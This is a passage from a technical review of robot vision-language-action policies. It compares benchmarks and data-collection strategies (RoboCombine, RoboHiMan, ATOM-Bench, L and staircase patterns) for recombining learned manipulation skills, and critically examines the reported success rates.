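Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Pose Robust Task Initialization (PRTI), trains each skill from a wider range of starting states. It collects states from the late parts of successful single-skill recordings, where the arm and objects are likely to be positioned as they would be at a handoff between skills. For each skill, it keeps the states from which that skill is still possible and records the skill again from them in simulation. Training mixes these recordings with the standard ones in equal numbers and never includes a complete sequence.

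The base policy in this experiment is a π0.5 checkpoint trained on RoboTwin, the simulator that RoboCombine builds on. Zhang and colleagues compare PRTI with two controls, all with correct order and timing. One trains on starting states with random changes, to see whether any kind of variety helps. The other returns the robot to its standard pose between the two skills but leaves the objects where they are. The published success and conversion rates also determine how many attempts completed the first step:

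| Method | First step completed, out of 380 | Both steps completed | Ordered success | Transition conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 133 (35%) | 10 | 2.63% | 7.5% |
| Random starting states | 128 (34%) | 16 | 4.21% | 12.5% |
| Robot reset between skills | 121 (32%) | 36 | 9.47% | 29.8% |
| PRTI | 173 (46%) | 69 | 18.16% | 39.9% |

The conversion rates are good evidence for the start-state gap. Returning the arms to their usual pose makes the second skill four times as likely to succeed, and training from realistic handoff states helps at least as much. Randomizing the start states helps little, presumably because many of the random states never occur in a real sequence.

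But the start-state gap can't explain the first column. The base policy completes the first step, which involves no handoff, in only 35% of attempts, while the same skills succeed about 80% of the time in isolation. A likely reason is that the scene has to contain the objects for both skills, while the recordings of each skill show only that skill's objects. Repeating the first step without the second skill's objects would test this.

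PRTI raises first-step success as well as conversion, so better handoffs explain only part of its benefit. Roughly half of its 8.7-point lead over the robot reset comes from the first step, and the ten-point difference in conversion between the two methods is less than two standard errors. PRTI does have a practical advantage because it needs no extra movement between skills, and on a real robot that movement could knock something over.

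With PRTI, π0.5 reached 18.16%, slightly below the 19.7% that Motus reached without it. π0.5 was the weakest of the four policies, so it had a lot of room for improvement, and the experiment doesn't show how much PRTI would help a stronger policy.

### Arm position, camera view and moved objects

Resetting the robot helped much more in another simulator. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, chained π0.5's skills from LIBERO's Goal suite. They ran 64 ordered pairs of skills that act on different objects, ten times each. They then replayed the resulting 640 handoffs from saved states, changing one thing at a time before the second skill began.

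| Condition for the second skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Performed alone | 98.0% |
| Directly after another skill | 14.2% |
| Arm returned to its starting pose | 82.8% |
| Arm returned, and moved objects hidden from the cameras | 84.5% |
| Arm returned, and moved objects put back | 92.8% |

The arm's position accounts for 69 of the 84 points lost. Most of the rest comes from objects that the first skill moved, and the problem is physical rather than visual. After π0.5 opened the middle drawer, every attempt to push a plate to the front of the stove failed because the arm hit the drawer. Hiding the drawer from the cameras made no difference, but closing it led to success in all ten attempts. The open drawer caused at least six failures in ten for five of the nine possible next skills, but at most one in ten for three others. Whether a handoff state causes failures therefore depends on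 the path the policy usually takes for the next skill.

RoboCombine's reset raised conversion to only 30%, also with a version of π0.5. The scenes may explain the difference. The Goal tasks share a scene, so once the arm is back in position, the second skill starts in familiar surroundings except for whatever the first skill moved. RoboCombine puts together objects from different training tasks, so its scenes are unfamiliar from the start, which would also explain why its first steps so often fail.

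Zhang, Xiang and Chen's remedy is to rearrange the scene and leave the policy unchanged. They ran each skill alone, divided the workspace into one-centimetre cubes, and recorded the share of successful runs in which the arm, the gripper or a carried object passed through each cube. Before a skill begins, their method resets the arm and checks whether any object moved earlier occupies a cube that was entered in at least 5% of that skill's successful runs. If one does, a short hand-written program closes the drawer or moves the object aside.

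On 128 chains of three or four steps involving drawers, this method, which also chooses a suitable order, completed 93.8%, compared with 29.7% for returning the arm and running the skills in a random order. The hand-written code was essential because π0.5 closed the drawer only once in 280 attempts when instructed to. The method works only if someone can write such a program for each obstruction, and the simulated sensors are cleaner than a real camera would be.

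*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) found a similar contrast in another set of VLA skills. When each skill started close to a state from a successful demonstration, placing an object on a surface succeeded in 6 of 6 attempts and picking one up in 28 of 29. The skills became unreliable when they had to start where earlier skills had stopped. The paper hypothesizes that more recordings from the same curated states would mostly add data where the skills already work. The handoff explanation is therefore a version of the thin-coverage one, but the missing data are physical states rather than combinations of elements.

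### Physical robots

RoboCombine also has a real-robot test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 16 atomic tasks with a two-armed AgileX robot, using a drawer, plates, buttons, a cube, and a toy persimmon or similar object. They tested it on 13 sequences of two to five steps, divided into the same three groups as in simulation, with five attempts per sequence. The score is mean progress, which gives credit for partial success. In a two-step sequence, a robot gets 0.5 for completing the first step, 0.7 once it has switched to the second, and 1 for completing both.

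| Method | Recorded sequences | Partly overlapping | Disjoint | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction, single-skill training | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Whole instruction, some sequences in training | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| One skill at a time, correct order | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Correct order and timing | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Correct order and timing, with PRTI | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

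Training on some complete sequences helped with those sequences and similar ones but lowered progress on disjoint ones from 0.18 to 0.05. Giving the policy one skill at a time worked much better on new sequences. The recorded group includes moving a cube out of the drawer, which succeeded in only two or three of ten isolated attempts, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.77 across the groups doesn't mean that novelty made the task easier.

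PRTI added only 0.05 on the real robot, which is weak evidence because each sequence was attempted just five times. PRTI also had less to fix there. The real-robot skills share one workspace, as LIBERO's Goal tasks do, so the policy may have already seen the second skill's objects while learning the first.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ATOM-Bench*, found much lower scores on physical robots when they counted only complete successes. On each of two robots, they fine-tuned five policies on 15 atomic tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task, and tested them on 12 unseen compositions. Some of these combine a movement with conditions in the instruction, such as a colour or a number of objects, so they test more than chaining. π0.5 did best but completed only 15.8% of attempts on the single-arm robot and 16.7% on the two-armed one. On the single-arm robot's atomic tasks, it had scored 94%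 when the instruction was the difficult part and 46% when the movement was.

Wu and colleagues estimate how much of the failure comes from composition with the formula

max(0, A − P) / (1 − P),

where A is the policy's average progress on the skills that a task requires, measured separately, and P is its progress on the whole task. For π0.5 on the single-arm robot, the average is 74%. This is probably too high, because skills in a chain depend on each other even when they combine perfectly. Suppose a task has three steps, each succeeds 80% of the time, and a failure ends the attempt. Average progress would then be (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51)/3, or 65%, and the formula would blame composition for 43% of the shortfall, although the skills worked as well together as alone. π0.5's 74% is far enough above this to suggest a real problem with composition, but not one that accounts for three quarters of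 its failures.

### RoboHiMan's four levels of training data

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboHiMan*, varied how much a policy sees of complete sequences. Their simulated benchmark has ten atomic tasks, such as opening a drawer or taking a box out of a cupboard, and 12 compositional tasks built from them. Each also comes in versions with changed colours, textures, sizes, lighting, camera positions or extra objects. The training data grow in four levels:

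- L1 has 20 demonstrations of each atomic task.
- L2 adds one demonstration of each changed version of the atomic tasks, 104 in all.
- L3 adds five demonstrations of each of four compositional tasks. Two of them put a block into a drawer or take one out. The others move a box from a drawer to a cupboard, and drop rubbish into a dustpan before sweeping up dirt.
- L4 adds one demonstration of each changed version of those four tasks.

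The remaining eight compositional tasks never appear in training. Chen and colleagues trained four policies at every level. π0 and π0.5 output chunks of 50 joint commands. RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor predict only the next key position of the gripper, such as the one for grasping a handle. They also build a 3D picture of the scene from several cameras.

The table gives percentage success rates on all 12 compositional tasks, including the changed versions. A rule-based planner supplied the instruction for each step and switched instructions when it detected a change in contact between the gripper and an object. The last column gives each policy's success on the atomic tasks at L4.

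| Policy | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | Atomic tasks, L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-2 | 28.1 | 28.7 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 60.3 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 0.4 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 33.5 | 89.8 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 55.3 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 55.6 |

At L1 and L2, all 12 tasks are unseen compositions, and π0 and π0.5 solved none of them, although they solved about half of the atomic tasks. At L4, they did moderately well on the four tasks in the training data and failed almost completely on the other eight. If they scored zero on those eight, their averages imply scores of about 20% and 32% on the four trained tasks. Changes in appearance can't be the main reason for the low scores, because π0.5 scored only 11.4% at L4 when the appearance was unchanged.

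The untrained tasks are mostly longer than the trained ones, which weakens the comparison between them. The four trained tasks each have four steps, counting grasping a handle and pulling it as separate steps, while six of the eight untrained tasks have between five and nine. A policy that was equally good at every step would still do worse on the longer tasks. The zeros at L1 and L2 are stronger evidence because they include the four-step tasks.

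RVT-2 solved 28% of the compositional tasks after training only on atomic ones, and at L4 its success on trained and untrained tasks was similar. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that none of the policies generalises effectively to unseen compositions therefore seems too pessimistic for RVT-2. Predicting the next key position may make RVT-2 less dependent on where the arm starts, but that can't be the whole reason for its results, since 3D Diffuser Actor also predicts the next key position and scored 0.4% at L1.

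### Do planners help?

RoboHiMan's results depend heavily on the planner. Without one, the policies had to follow the complete instruction, and none solved more than 0.6% of the compositional tasks at any level. With the rule-based planner, RVT-2's success rate rose from zero to between 28% and 40%, but π0 and π0.5 did not improve until the training data included some complete sequences. A correct plan is therefore necessary but not sufficient, which agrees with RoboCombine's results.

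The rule-based planner has access to annotated boundaries between steps. Most of its benefit disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced it with a learned planner, a vision-language model (Qwen2.5-VL) fine-tuned to name the next step from camera images and the full instruction. On images from compositional tasks, the learned planner named the correct step 15% of the time at L1 and 31% at L4. Combined with RVT-2, it solved at most 1.3% of the compositional tasks, compared with 39.5% for the rule-based planner at the same level. One wrong step is enough to ruin a sequence, so even a moderately accurate planner can fail at almost every task.

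On a real robot, the rule-based approach raised π0.5's success on four compositional tasks from 17.5% to 47.5%. With extra objects, changed positions or people interfering, success rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. Each figure comes from 40 attempts, and the training data included a demonstration of one of the four tasks. The planner in this test moved to the next skill once the arm had stayed idle near its initial pose for a fixed time. Each skill therefore began with the arm roughly where its training recordings began, much as in the robot resets. This may partly explain why π0.5 did so much better here than in simulation.

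### Two arms in new combinations

A policy that controls two arms may also have to perform familiar skills in a new order, at the same time for the first time, or in a new pairing between the arms. *SkillVLA* (Zhai, Huang and colleagues) argued that two-armed VLAs should be able to reuse each arm's skills in new pairings. *Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation with 100 demonstrations of each of six tasks, such as stacking two bowls.

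Suppose the left arm picks up and places its bowl before the right arm moves in every demonstration. A new test might require the right arm to go first, or both arms to pick up their bowls within a set time of each other. Another kind of test combines skills from two tasks, such as placing a cube from one task in a bowl from another. The benchmark includes 17 of these unseen compositions, each with 100 attempts. It gives each arm the correct instruction at each stage, so the policy doesn't have to plan.

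A standard π0.5 policy controlling both arms succeeded in 37.0% of attempts on the six training tasks and 2.9% on the 17 unseen compositions. Almost all of the successes on unseen compositions came from one task, which keeps the original timing but puts a bowl in the cabinet instead of the usual object. π0.5 succeeded in 49% of attempts on that task and only once in 1,600 attempts on the other 16. Replacing the object was therefore much easier for it than changing when the arms moved. Using a separate π0.5 policy for each arm raised the average on unseen compositions to only 5.5%, and the arms often collided because neither had learned to wait for the other.

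Zhang, Ran and colleagues then changed the network in three ways. They gave each arm its own group of action tokens. They added a small set of weights for each type of skill, such as picking or pushing, which either arm can use. They also limited attention so that the part of the network producing one arm's actions can't directly read the other arm's instructions, wrist camera or planned actions. Both arms still share the main camera's view. The table gives success rates in per cent, first on unseen compositions and then on the training tasks. All the networks in it have separate action tokens.

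| | Standard attention | Limited attention |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights only | 3.8 / 45.0 | 5.8 / 25.0 |
| Added weights for each skill | 6.0 / 41.3 | 21.5 / 27.2 |

Neither of the last two changes helps much alone, but together they raise success on unseen compositions to 21.5%. One explanation is that each arm's behaviour in the demonstrations reliably occurs with a particular behaviour of the other arm, so a network with unrestricted attention can learn the pair as one routine, much like the scene shortcuts in LIBERO. Limiting attention makes that harder, and the skill weights give the network something reusable to learn instead. Because the demonstrations stayed the same, the gain is also evidence for the architecture explanation. That evidence is confounded, though, because the skill weights come with additional training on skill labels and the attention change also affects how each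 arm's own actions relate to one another.

Despite this improvement, the combined network did worse than the standard π0.5 policy on the training tasks, and its success rate was just 8.7% on the unseen tests that only required the arms to act at the same time. The same trade-off appeared with two physical arms after training on 150 demonstrations. Over five unseen compositions with 20 attempts each, the combined network succeeded in 39% of attempts and the separate policies in 10%, but on the training tasks the separate policies succeeded in 70% and the combined network in 60%.

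## Choosing which combinations to demonstrate: data-collection experiments

The two-arm experiments kept the demonstrations fixed and changed the network. Other experiments have kept the policy and the number of demonstrations fixed and changed which combinations people record. These experiments directly test the thin-coverage explanation. CompoSuite's restricted split changed coverage too, but it also cut the number of training tasks.

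### Patterns on a grid

Someone has to rearrange the scene between demonstrations, for instance by swapping the fork or raising the table. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) count each change to one factor as one unit of effort and compare several patterns for choosing which combinations to demonstrate.

Suppose the task is to put a fork in a container, with four forks and four table heights. For three of the patterns, the table shows which of the 16 fork-height combinations are recorded.

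| | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork 1 | L, staircase, diagonal | L | L | L |
| Fork 2 | L, staircase | staircase, diagonal | | |
| Fork 3 | L | staircase | staircase, diagonal | |
| Fork 4 | L | | staircase | staircase, diagonal |

The L starts from a base setting (fork 1, height 1) and varies one factor at a time, with the other at its base value. The staircase also changes one factor at a time but keeps each change, so the fork changes, then the height, then the fork again. The diagonal changes both at once. With ten demonstrations per cell, the costs are as follows, counting the first scene as two changes:

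| Pattern | Cells recorded | Demonstrations | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base setting only | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| One factor varied | 4 | 40 | 5 |
| Diagonal | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| L | 7 | 70 | 8 |
| Staircase | 7 | 70 | 8 |
| Full grid | 16 | 160 | 17 |

With five factors of four values each and 10 demonstrations per cell, the full grid needs 10,240 demonstrations across 1,024 cells, while the L and the staircase each need 160 demonstrations across 16 cells.

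The L and the staircase have the same coverage counts. In the five-factor case, both contain every element, 70 of the 160 possible pairs, and equal numbers of triples and larger groups. But the staircase is more balanced. In the L, each base element appears in 13 of the 16 recorded combinations, while every other element appears in only one, much like the rare element in CompoSuite's restricted split. In the staircase, no element appears in more than five. The L's combinations also differ from the base in at most one factor, whereas a randomly chosen test task differs in almost four of the five on average.

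### Simulated results

Gao, Xie and colleagues trained BC policies from camera images on two simulated tasks, pick-and-place and opening a door. They varied the object's texture and position, the table's texture, the camera's position and the distracting objects around the target, using ten values for each. Each data-collection pattern got a total of 100 demonstrations when two factors varied and 1,000 when all five did.

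When two factors varied, the diagonal, the L and the staircase generally beat randomly chosen combinations. They often did nearly as well as the full grid, with 20 changes instead of about 100. When all five factors varied, giving 100,000 combinations, only the staircase clearly beat random choice.

Random choice is at a disadvantage in this comparison because each new random combination counts as a change to every factor. With 50 changes and five factors, it records only ten combinations, which include on average about 65% of each factor's ten values. Some of its test tasks therefore contain values missing from its training data, so they aren't new combinations of familiar values. The L records 46 combinations with the same number of changes and includes every value, yet it had no clear advantage over random choice. The staircase also records 46 combinations, so its lead over the L can't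 come from the number of combinations or from coverage of individual values. The likely reasons are balance and variety.

The staircase was also the only pattern that improved substantially when the researchers doubled the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 without adding any changes. In Procgen, Mediratta and colleagues had found that more data from the same 200 levels barely helped. The results are compatible if extra data helps only when it comes from varied enough combinations, though the studies differ in many other ways.

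### A real kitchen and a large prior dataset

For the real experiments, a person teleoperated a small WidowX arm to put a fork in a container in an office kitchen. The factors were the fork's type and position, the container, the table's height and the table's texture, with four values each. Gao and colleagues recorded 160 demonstrations for each pattern. They trained some policies on these alone. They pretrained others on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations on many tasks, and then trained them on a mixture that was three quarters new data.

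They tested pairs of changes in the original kitchen, with 90 unseen compositions in all. They also took the robot to two other kitchens.

| Demonstrations | Unseen pairs, new data only | Unseen pairs, with BridgeData V2 | Other kitchens, new data only | Other kitchens, with BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base setting only | not tested | 22/90 | not tested | 1/40 |
| L | 28/90 | 59/90 | 11/40 | 24/40 |
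| Staircase | not tested | not tested | 0/40 | 31/40 |

Varied demonstrations and prior data each gave low scores without the other, but together they solved about two thirds of the unseen pairs. The prior data had to include robot actions. On a subset of 27 pairs, the L policy solved 2 with a frozen R3M encoder and 0 with a frozen VC-1 encoder, both of which are image encoders pretrained for robotics. The policy trained with BridgeData V2 solved 15.

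Policies also did better when BridgeData V2 stayed in the training mix than when it was used only for pretraining. Policies pretrained on it and then trained on the new demonstrations alone scored 21/40 in the other kitchens with the staircase and 15/40 with the L. Continuing to mix in the old data raised these scores to 31/40 and 24/40. The staircase's lead over the L is less than two standard errors in both comparisons, but it also led in simulation. The other kitchens also had new countertops, lighting and clutter, so these scores don't reflect recombination alone.

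Some pairs of factors were much harder than others. With BridgeData V2, the L policy solved 8 of 9 combinations of a new fork and a new table texture but only 2 of 9 combinations of a new fork position and a new table height. Position and height together determine how the arm must reach the fork, so a new combination requires a grasp that no demonstration shows, while a new texture should leave the motion unchanged. Gao and colleagues suggest recording physical factors like these more exhaustively. This is consistent with the results from CompoSuite, where the robot arm was one of the elements that transferred worst.

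A policy can also fail on an unseen pair because it can't handle one of the elements alone. When the researchers added the fork's orientation as a factor, the policy couldn't handle a new orientation even with every other factor at its base value. They had to raise the share of orientation data to half of each new-data training batch before testing combinations. They also tried to combine a new task with the recorded variation by training a policy on L data for putting the fork in and base-setting data for taking it out, but the policy couldn't take the fork out in the varied settings.

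Without BridgeData V2, policies trained on varied data did unexpectedly poorly when unfamiliar distracting objects were present. The L and staircase policies each succeeded in only 9 of 15 attempts, while the base-setting policy succeeded in at least 14. Neither pattern had varied the distracting objects, and the researchers suspect that the patterns introduced accidental correlations. With BridgeData V2, all three policies succeeded in all 15 attempts.

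### Which words a policy relies on

The kitchen patterns treat every factor alike, whereas Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, suggest recording more data for the parts of an instruction that a policy tends to neglect. Their simulated instructions follow a template with five factors, as in "grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table". The verb, size, colour and object each have six values and the location has five, which gives 6,480 instructions.

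To compare two factors, they pair the values of the factors one to one in the training data, so that red always goes with cubes, blue with cups, and so on. They fine-tune the policy on 300 such demonstrations, then ask for a red cup in a scene that contains only a red cube and a blue cup. If the robot goes for the cube, it is following colour, and if it goes for the cup, it is following the object's name. To test verbs, they use a scene with the object named in the instruction and the object that the instructed verb went with in training. The robot may then apply the instructed verb to the wrong object, or handle the named object with the verb it went with in training.

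With N₁ and N₂ as the numbers of attempts that follow each factor, the factor dominance rate is

(N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂).

The score is 0 when the policy follows both factors equally often and 1 when it always follows the first. π0.5 scored 0.57 for colour against object, so it followed colour in about 79% of the attempts where it followed either one. Qi and colleagues rank the factors by how many others each beats by more than 0.05. Across six policies, the usual order was colour, object, location, verb and size.

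Colour has a large lead over the other ways of picking out an object, and size is clearly weak. The verb's rank is much less certain. π0.5 preferred colour to the verb by only 0.04 and location to the verb by 0.07. Each rate comes from 400 attempts, so its sampling error is at least 0.05, as large as the threshold. When Qi and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.10, π0.5's verb tied with the object and ranked above location. In OpenVLA-OFT's ranking, location came last, below size. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the videos and agreed with human labels on 88.7% of a sample of 80.

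Another complication is that the robot can't do what the instruction asks in the colour and object test. Li and colleagues distinguish this from their own tests, which always include a correct target. A policy's preference between two wrong objects may not show which words it would ignore if the right one were there. Still, Li and colleagues' results support part of the ranking, because two of the policies they tested followed colour instructions.

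### Recording more of the weak factor

Qi and colleagues' pattern, V, extends the staircase. Suppose the policy neglects height in the grid of forks and heights. V then records the staircase's seven cells and two more that complete the column for height 1, so that one height appears with every fork. With three or more factors, V adds a column for each of the weakest ones. The paper's general algorithm would fill 14 of the 16 cells, but the nine-cell version fits the paper's description for two factors and its stated number of changes.

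They compared V with the L and with random combinations, using equal numbers of demonstrations and equal numbers of changes. They used the general ranking of factors without measuring it again for each policy. In simulation, V beat the better of the two alternatives by 10 points when colour and object varied and by 7 when colour and location did. With three factors, the lead reached 15 points. With all five, V did better with 400 demonstrations than the alternatives did with 800.

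V did worst on pairs that involve size. With verb and size, π0.5 scored 51% using V and 68% using random combinations. With colour and size, the L matched or beat V. Colour dominates size about as strongly as it dominates the object's name, so if V worked by correcting the imbalance, colour and size should have been one of its best pairs. Qi and colleagues argue that size is hard to learn from any small dataset because it depends on comparing objects.

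On a physical UR5 arm, they fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on three tasks, each with 16 instructions. The tasks were to put a bun of a given colour into a given steamer basket, to put a given sauce on a given part of a pizza, and to do one of four things with a cup of a given colour. The table gives successes out of 48 attempts.

| Pattern | Buns, 100 demonstrations | Buns, 200 demonstrations | Pizza, 100 | Cups, 100 |
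|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 11 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Random | 18 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| V | 26 | 31 | 30 | 32 |

Across the four columns, V succeeded in 62% of attempts, random combinations in 46% and the L in 33%. These differences are too large to be explained by chance in the test attempts, and V with 100 bun demonstrations beat both alternatives with 200. This is good evidence that the choice of combinations matters when the number of demonstrations is fixed, as the thin-coverage explanation predicts.

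This result is weaker evidence that the diagnosis helps. V contains the whole staircase, which was the best pattern in the earlier experiments, and Qi and colleagues didn't test the staircase by itself. They also didn't test a version that completes a row for the strong factor instead of a column for the weak one. Either comparison would show whether knowing the neglected factor helps.

The scores also average over all 16 instructions, including those in the training set. A policy that always succeeded on V's nine recorded instructions and failed on the rest would score 56%, and V's scores range from 54% to 67%. Qi and colleagues do report results for each instruction for the buns with 200 demonstrations, and there V succeeds more often than random choice on instructions outside its training set.

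With 100 bun demonstrations, V also beat the full grid by a wide margin. The full grid gets about six demonstrations per cell and V gets about eleven, so each recorded instruction is easier to learn. In the 2024 simulations, the full grid was still the benchmark for the other strategies, even with only one demonstration in each of its 100 cells. The results may differ because most of those cells differed only in appearance, so every demonstration showed nearly the same motion, whereas sauces in four places need different motions, and each may take several demonstrations to learn.

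### Atomic skills recorded in an L

ATOM-Bench, the real-robot benchmark on which π0.5 completed about one in six unseen compositions, uses L-shaped training data. One arm pairs physical skills, such as pushing, pouring or standing a bottle upright, with the simplest possible instructions. The other pairs conditions in the instruction, such as a colour, a size or "exactly two", nearly always with ordinary pick-and-place. The unseen tasks combine skills from the first arm with conditions from the second, as in "push the non-red block into the right marked area".

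The table gives success rates in per cent for all five policies Wu and colleagues fine-tuned. The first three columns are for the single-arm robot.

| Policy | Physical skills | Instruction conditions | Unseen compositions | Unseen compositions, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 46 | 94 | 16 | 17 |
| Motus | 36 | 67 | 11 | 8 |
| LingBot-VLA | 38 | 54 | 3 | 0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 29 | 57 | 3 | 2 |
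| SmolVLA | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Low success rates on most individual skills limited performance on compositions. Averaged over policies and robots, pick-and-place succeeded 74% of the time, pouring 20%, pushing 16%, standing an object upright 11%, and opening drawers or lids 9%. Ten of the 12 single-arm compositions need a skill other than pick-and-place.

This gives another reason to distrust the formula that attributes 74% of π0.5's failures on that robot to composition, because the formula averages progress over a task's parts. A typical task has one physical skill, on which π0.5 averages 56% progress, and two conditions, on which it averages 96%. The average over the three parts is 83%, but a robot that can't push the block will fail the task however well it understands the instruction. Multiplying the success rates on the parts instead gives 0.46 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 41%. π0.5's actual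 success rate of 16% is still well below that, so composition does account for some of the failures.

Wu and colleagues also found that more than 90% of failed attempts came from poor execution on the correct object, choosing the wrong object or running out of time. ATOM-Bench's low scores may partly reflect its use of an L, which was the weakest pattern in the UR5 experiments and no better than random choice in the five-factor simulations. Nobody has tried a staircase on the same tasks, for example by recording "push the red block" alongside the plain skills.

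Combining data from different skills did help with most single-arm skills, where a π0.5 policy trained on all 15 atomic tasks did better than one trained only on that skill's 100 demonstrations. On the two-armed robot, however, several physical skills did better with their own policy, perhaps because each needs the hands to divide the work differently.

### Offline reinforcement learning where data are thin

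All of these collection experiments used forms of imitation. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of BC and offline RL on a physical Franka arm. The training data came from about 3,000 scripted attempts at four tasks: reaching a point, and sliding, lifting, or picking and placing a glass lid. The offline RL methods were IQL; AWAC, which also copies recorded actions with more weight on the valuable ones; and MOReL, which learns a model of how the world responds and trains a policy inside it. Each score is the highest reward reached in an attempt, averaged over 12 attempts, so it isn't a success rate.

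To thin the coverage, Zhou and colleagues deleted every sliding attempt in which the lid started in the centre of the table, then tested the agents there. BC scored 0.764, down from 0.791 with the full data. IQL scored 0.811 either way, and AWAC and MOReL scored slightly higher without the central recordings. Zhou and colleagues conclude that offline RL is less affected by the gap. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the test is mild, because BC lost less than 0.03 and the centre lies between two regions that the recordings do cover. The test also removes starting states rather than combinations of elements.

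Training across tasks produced larger differences. Offline RL can relabel old recordings with the reward for a new task, so an attempt to slide the lid also shows which actions move it closer to its target position. BC has no reward signal and copies the sliding. IQL trained only on sliding and lifting scored 0.842 on pick-and-place, while BC trained on the same data scored 0.605. BC trained on pick-and-place recordings scored 0.818.

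That result may not show a successful recombination of lifting and moving, because the reward also gives credit for grasping the lid and bringing it close to its goal. IQL trained on sliding alone already scored 0.810. Zhou and colleagues observed that agents trained on sliding data were good at grasping and then collected the reward for distance, so the scores don't show how often the lid ended up on the board. More data also didn't always help, as adding pick-and-place recordings to the sliding and lifting ones lowered IQL's score on lifting from 0.863 to 0.684.

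In another test, the researchers trained the agents on sliding to fixed goals, then moved the goal along a curve while the robot was working. BC got stuck and failed to trace a circle, a square or a figure eight, while the offline RL agents largely succeeded. These results favour offline RL when the recordings come from related tasks and someone can write a reward for the new one. Mediratta and colleagues found the opposite in Procgen, but the lid tasks share the same arm, object and table, so value estimates are more likely to stay accurate from one task to the next than across Procgen's varied levels.

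### What the makers of current models report

Companies that build robot models rarely publish tests of this kind. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20% to 30% faster. It is hard to infer the actual success rates from these relative gains, since a 100% gain could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

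The same model, together with a planning model, ran a humanoid robot on Mercedes-Benz production lines. The robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. That is a high rate for a working factory, but it measures reliability on one known job, and Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts. The company's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes a model that adapts to unexpected tasks but gives no figures for unseen compositions.

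An older model in the series came with a more detailed breakdown. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists average progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, for several kinds of change:

| Kind of test | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.83 |
| Changed appearance | 0.81 |
| Changed instruction | 0.76 |
| New task | 0.70 |
| Changed action | 0.54 |

The drop is largest when the robot has to move differently, which fits the pattern in the kitchen experiments and ATOM-Bench. However, these categories don't distinguish new combinations of familiar parts from new parts. Progress scores can also be much higher than success rates. On ATOM-Bench's single-arm compositions, π0.5 made 30% progress but completed 16% of attempts.

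Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, reports how performance grows with the time spent on each task. Success rose from 24.4% to 75.6%, compared with a rise from 13.3% to 33.3% for the previous version, so the newer model makes better use of extra data for a task. The collection experiments instead measure how much data for one task helps with a combination that nobody recorded.

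According to Li and colleagues, a claim of compositional generalisation requires evidence that the policy knows the parts, and a specified training set that doesn't contain the combination. ATOM-Bench meets this standard for its fine-tuning data, though each policy's pretraining data may have included similar combinations. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can check whether Gemini Robotics 2.5 meets it without knowing what the model was trained on. The company has released the model only to its robotics partners, so most laboratories can't yet run it on the tests used for π0.5 and GR00T.

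## How the suites measure composition and novelty

Success rates from different suites are hard to compare because each suite recombines different things and leaves different amounts of data out of training. BC scored 73% on unseen CompoSuite tasks after training on 224 of the 256 combinations, while Motus scored 20% on RoboCombine after training on none of the sequences, so we can't tell from these scores which agent recombines better.

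The table below compares the suites and also includes the simulated benchmark from *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, November 2026). *MESA* fine-tuned several policies on 70 one-armed tasks and tested them on 20 tasks that recombine the trained subtasks.

| Suite | What the tests recombine | Combinations in training | Success on the parts alone | Score | Attempts per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
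| CompoSuite, uniform split | Arm, object, obstacle, objective | 224 of 256 (88%) | No | Success at any moment | 96 |
| CompoSuite, restricted split | The same, with one rare element | 1 of the 64 tasks with that element (2%) | No | Success at any moment | 189 |
| OGBench, 4 × 4 puzzle | Starting pattern, goal pattern | Under 0.2% of pairs | No | Success over five goals | 6,000 |
| OGBench, 4 × 5 puzzle, a billion transitions | Starting pattern, goal pattern | Under 0.05% of pairs | No | Success over five goals | 900 |
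| LIBERO-PRO, changed tasks | Scene, instruction | None of those tested | No | Success | 50 per task |
| Cubes and plates, physical arm | Cube, plate | 4 of 16 (25%) | No | Success | 60 |
| RoboCombine | Two skills in sequence | None | Yes | Ordered success, transition conversion | 380 |
| RoboHiMan, L1 and L4 | Skills in longer sequences | None at L1, 4 of 12 at L4 | Yes | Success | 40 in the physical test |
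| Two-arm benchmark | Order, timing and pairing of the arms' skills | 6 of 23 (26%) | No | Success with the right order and timing | 1,700 |
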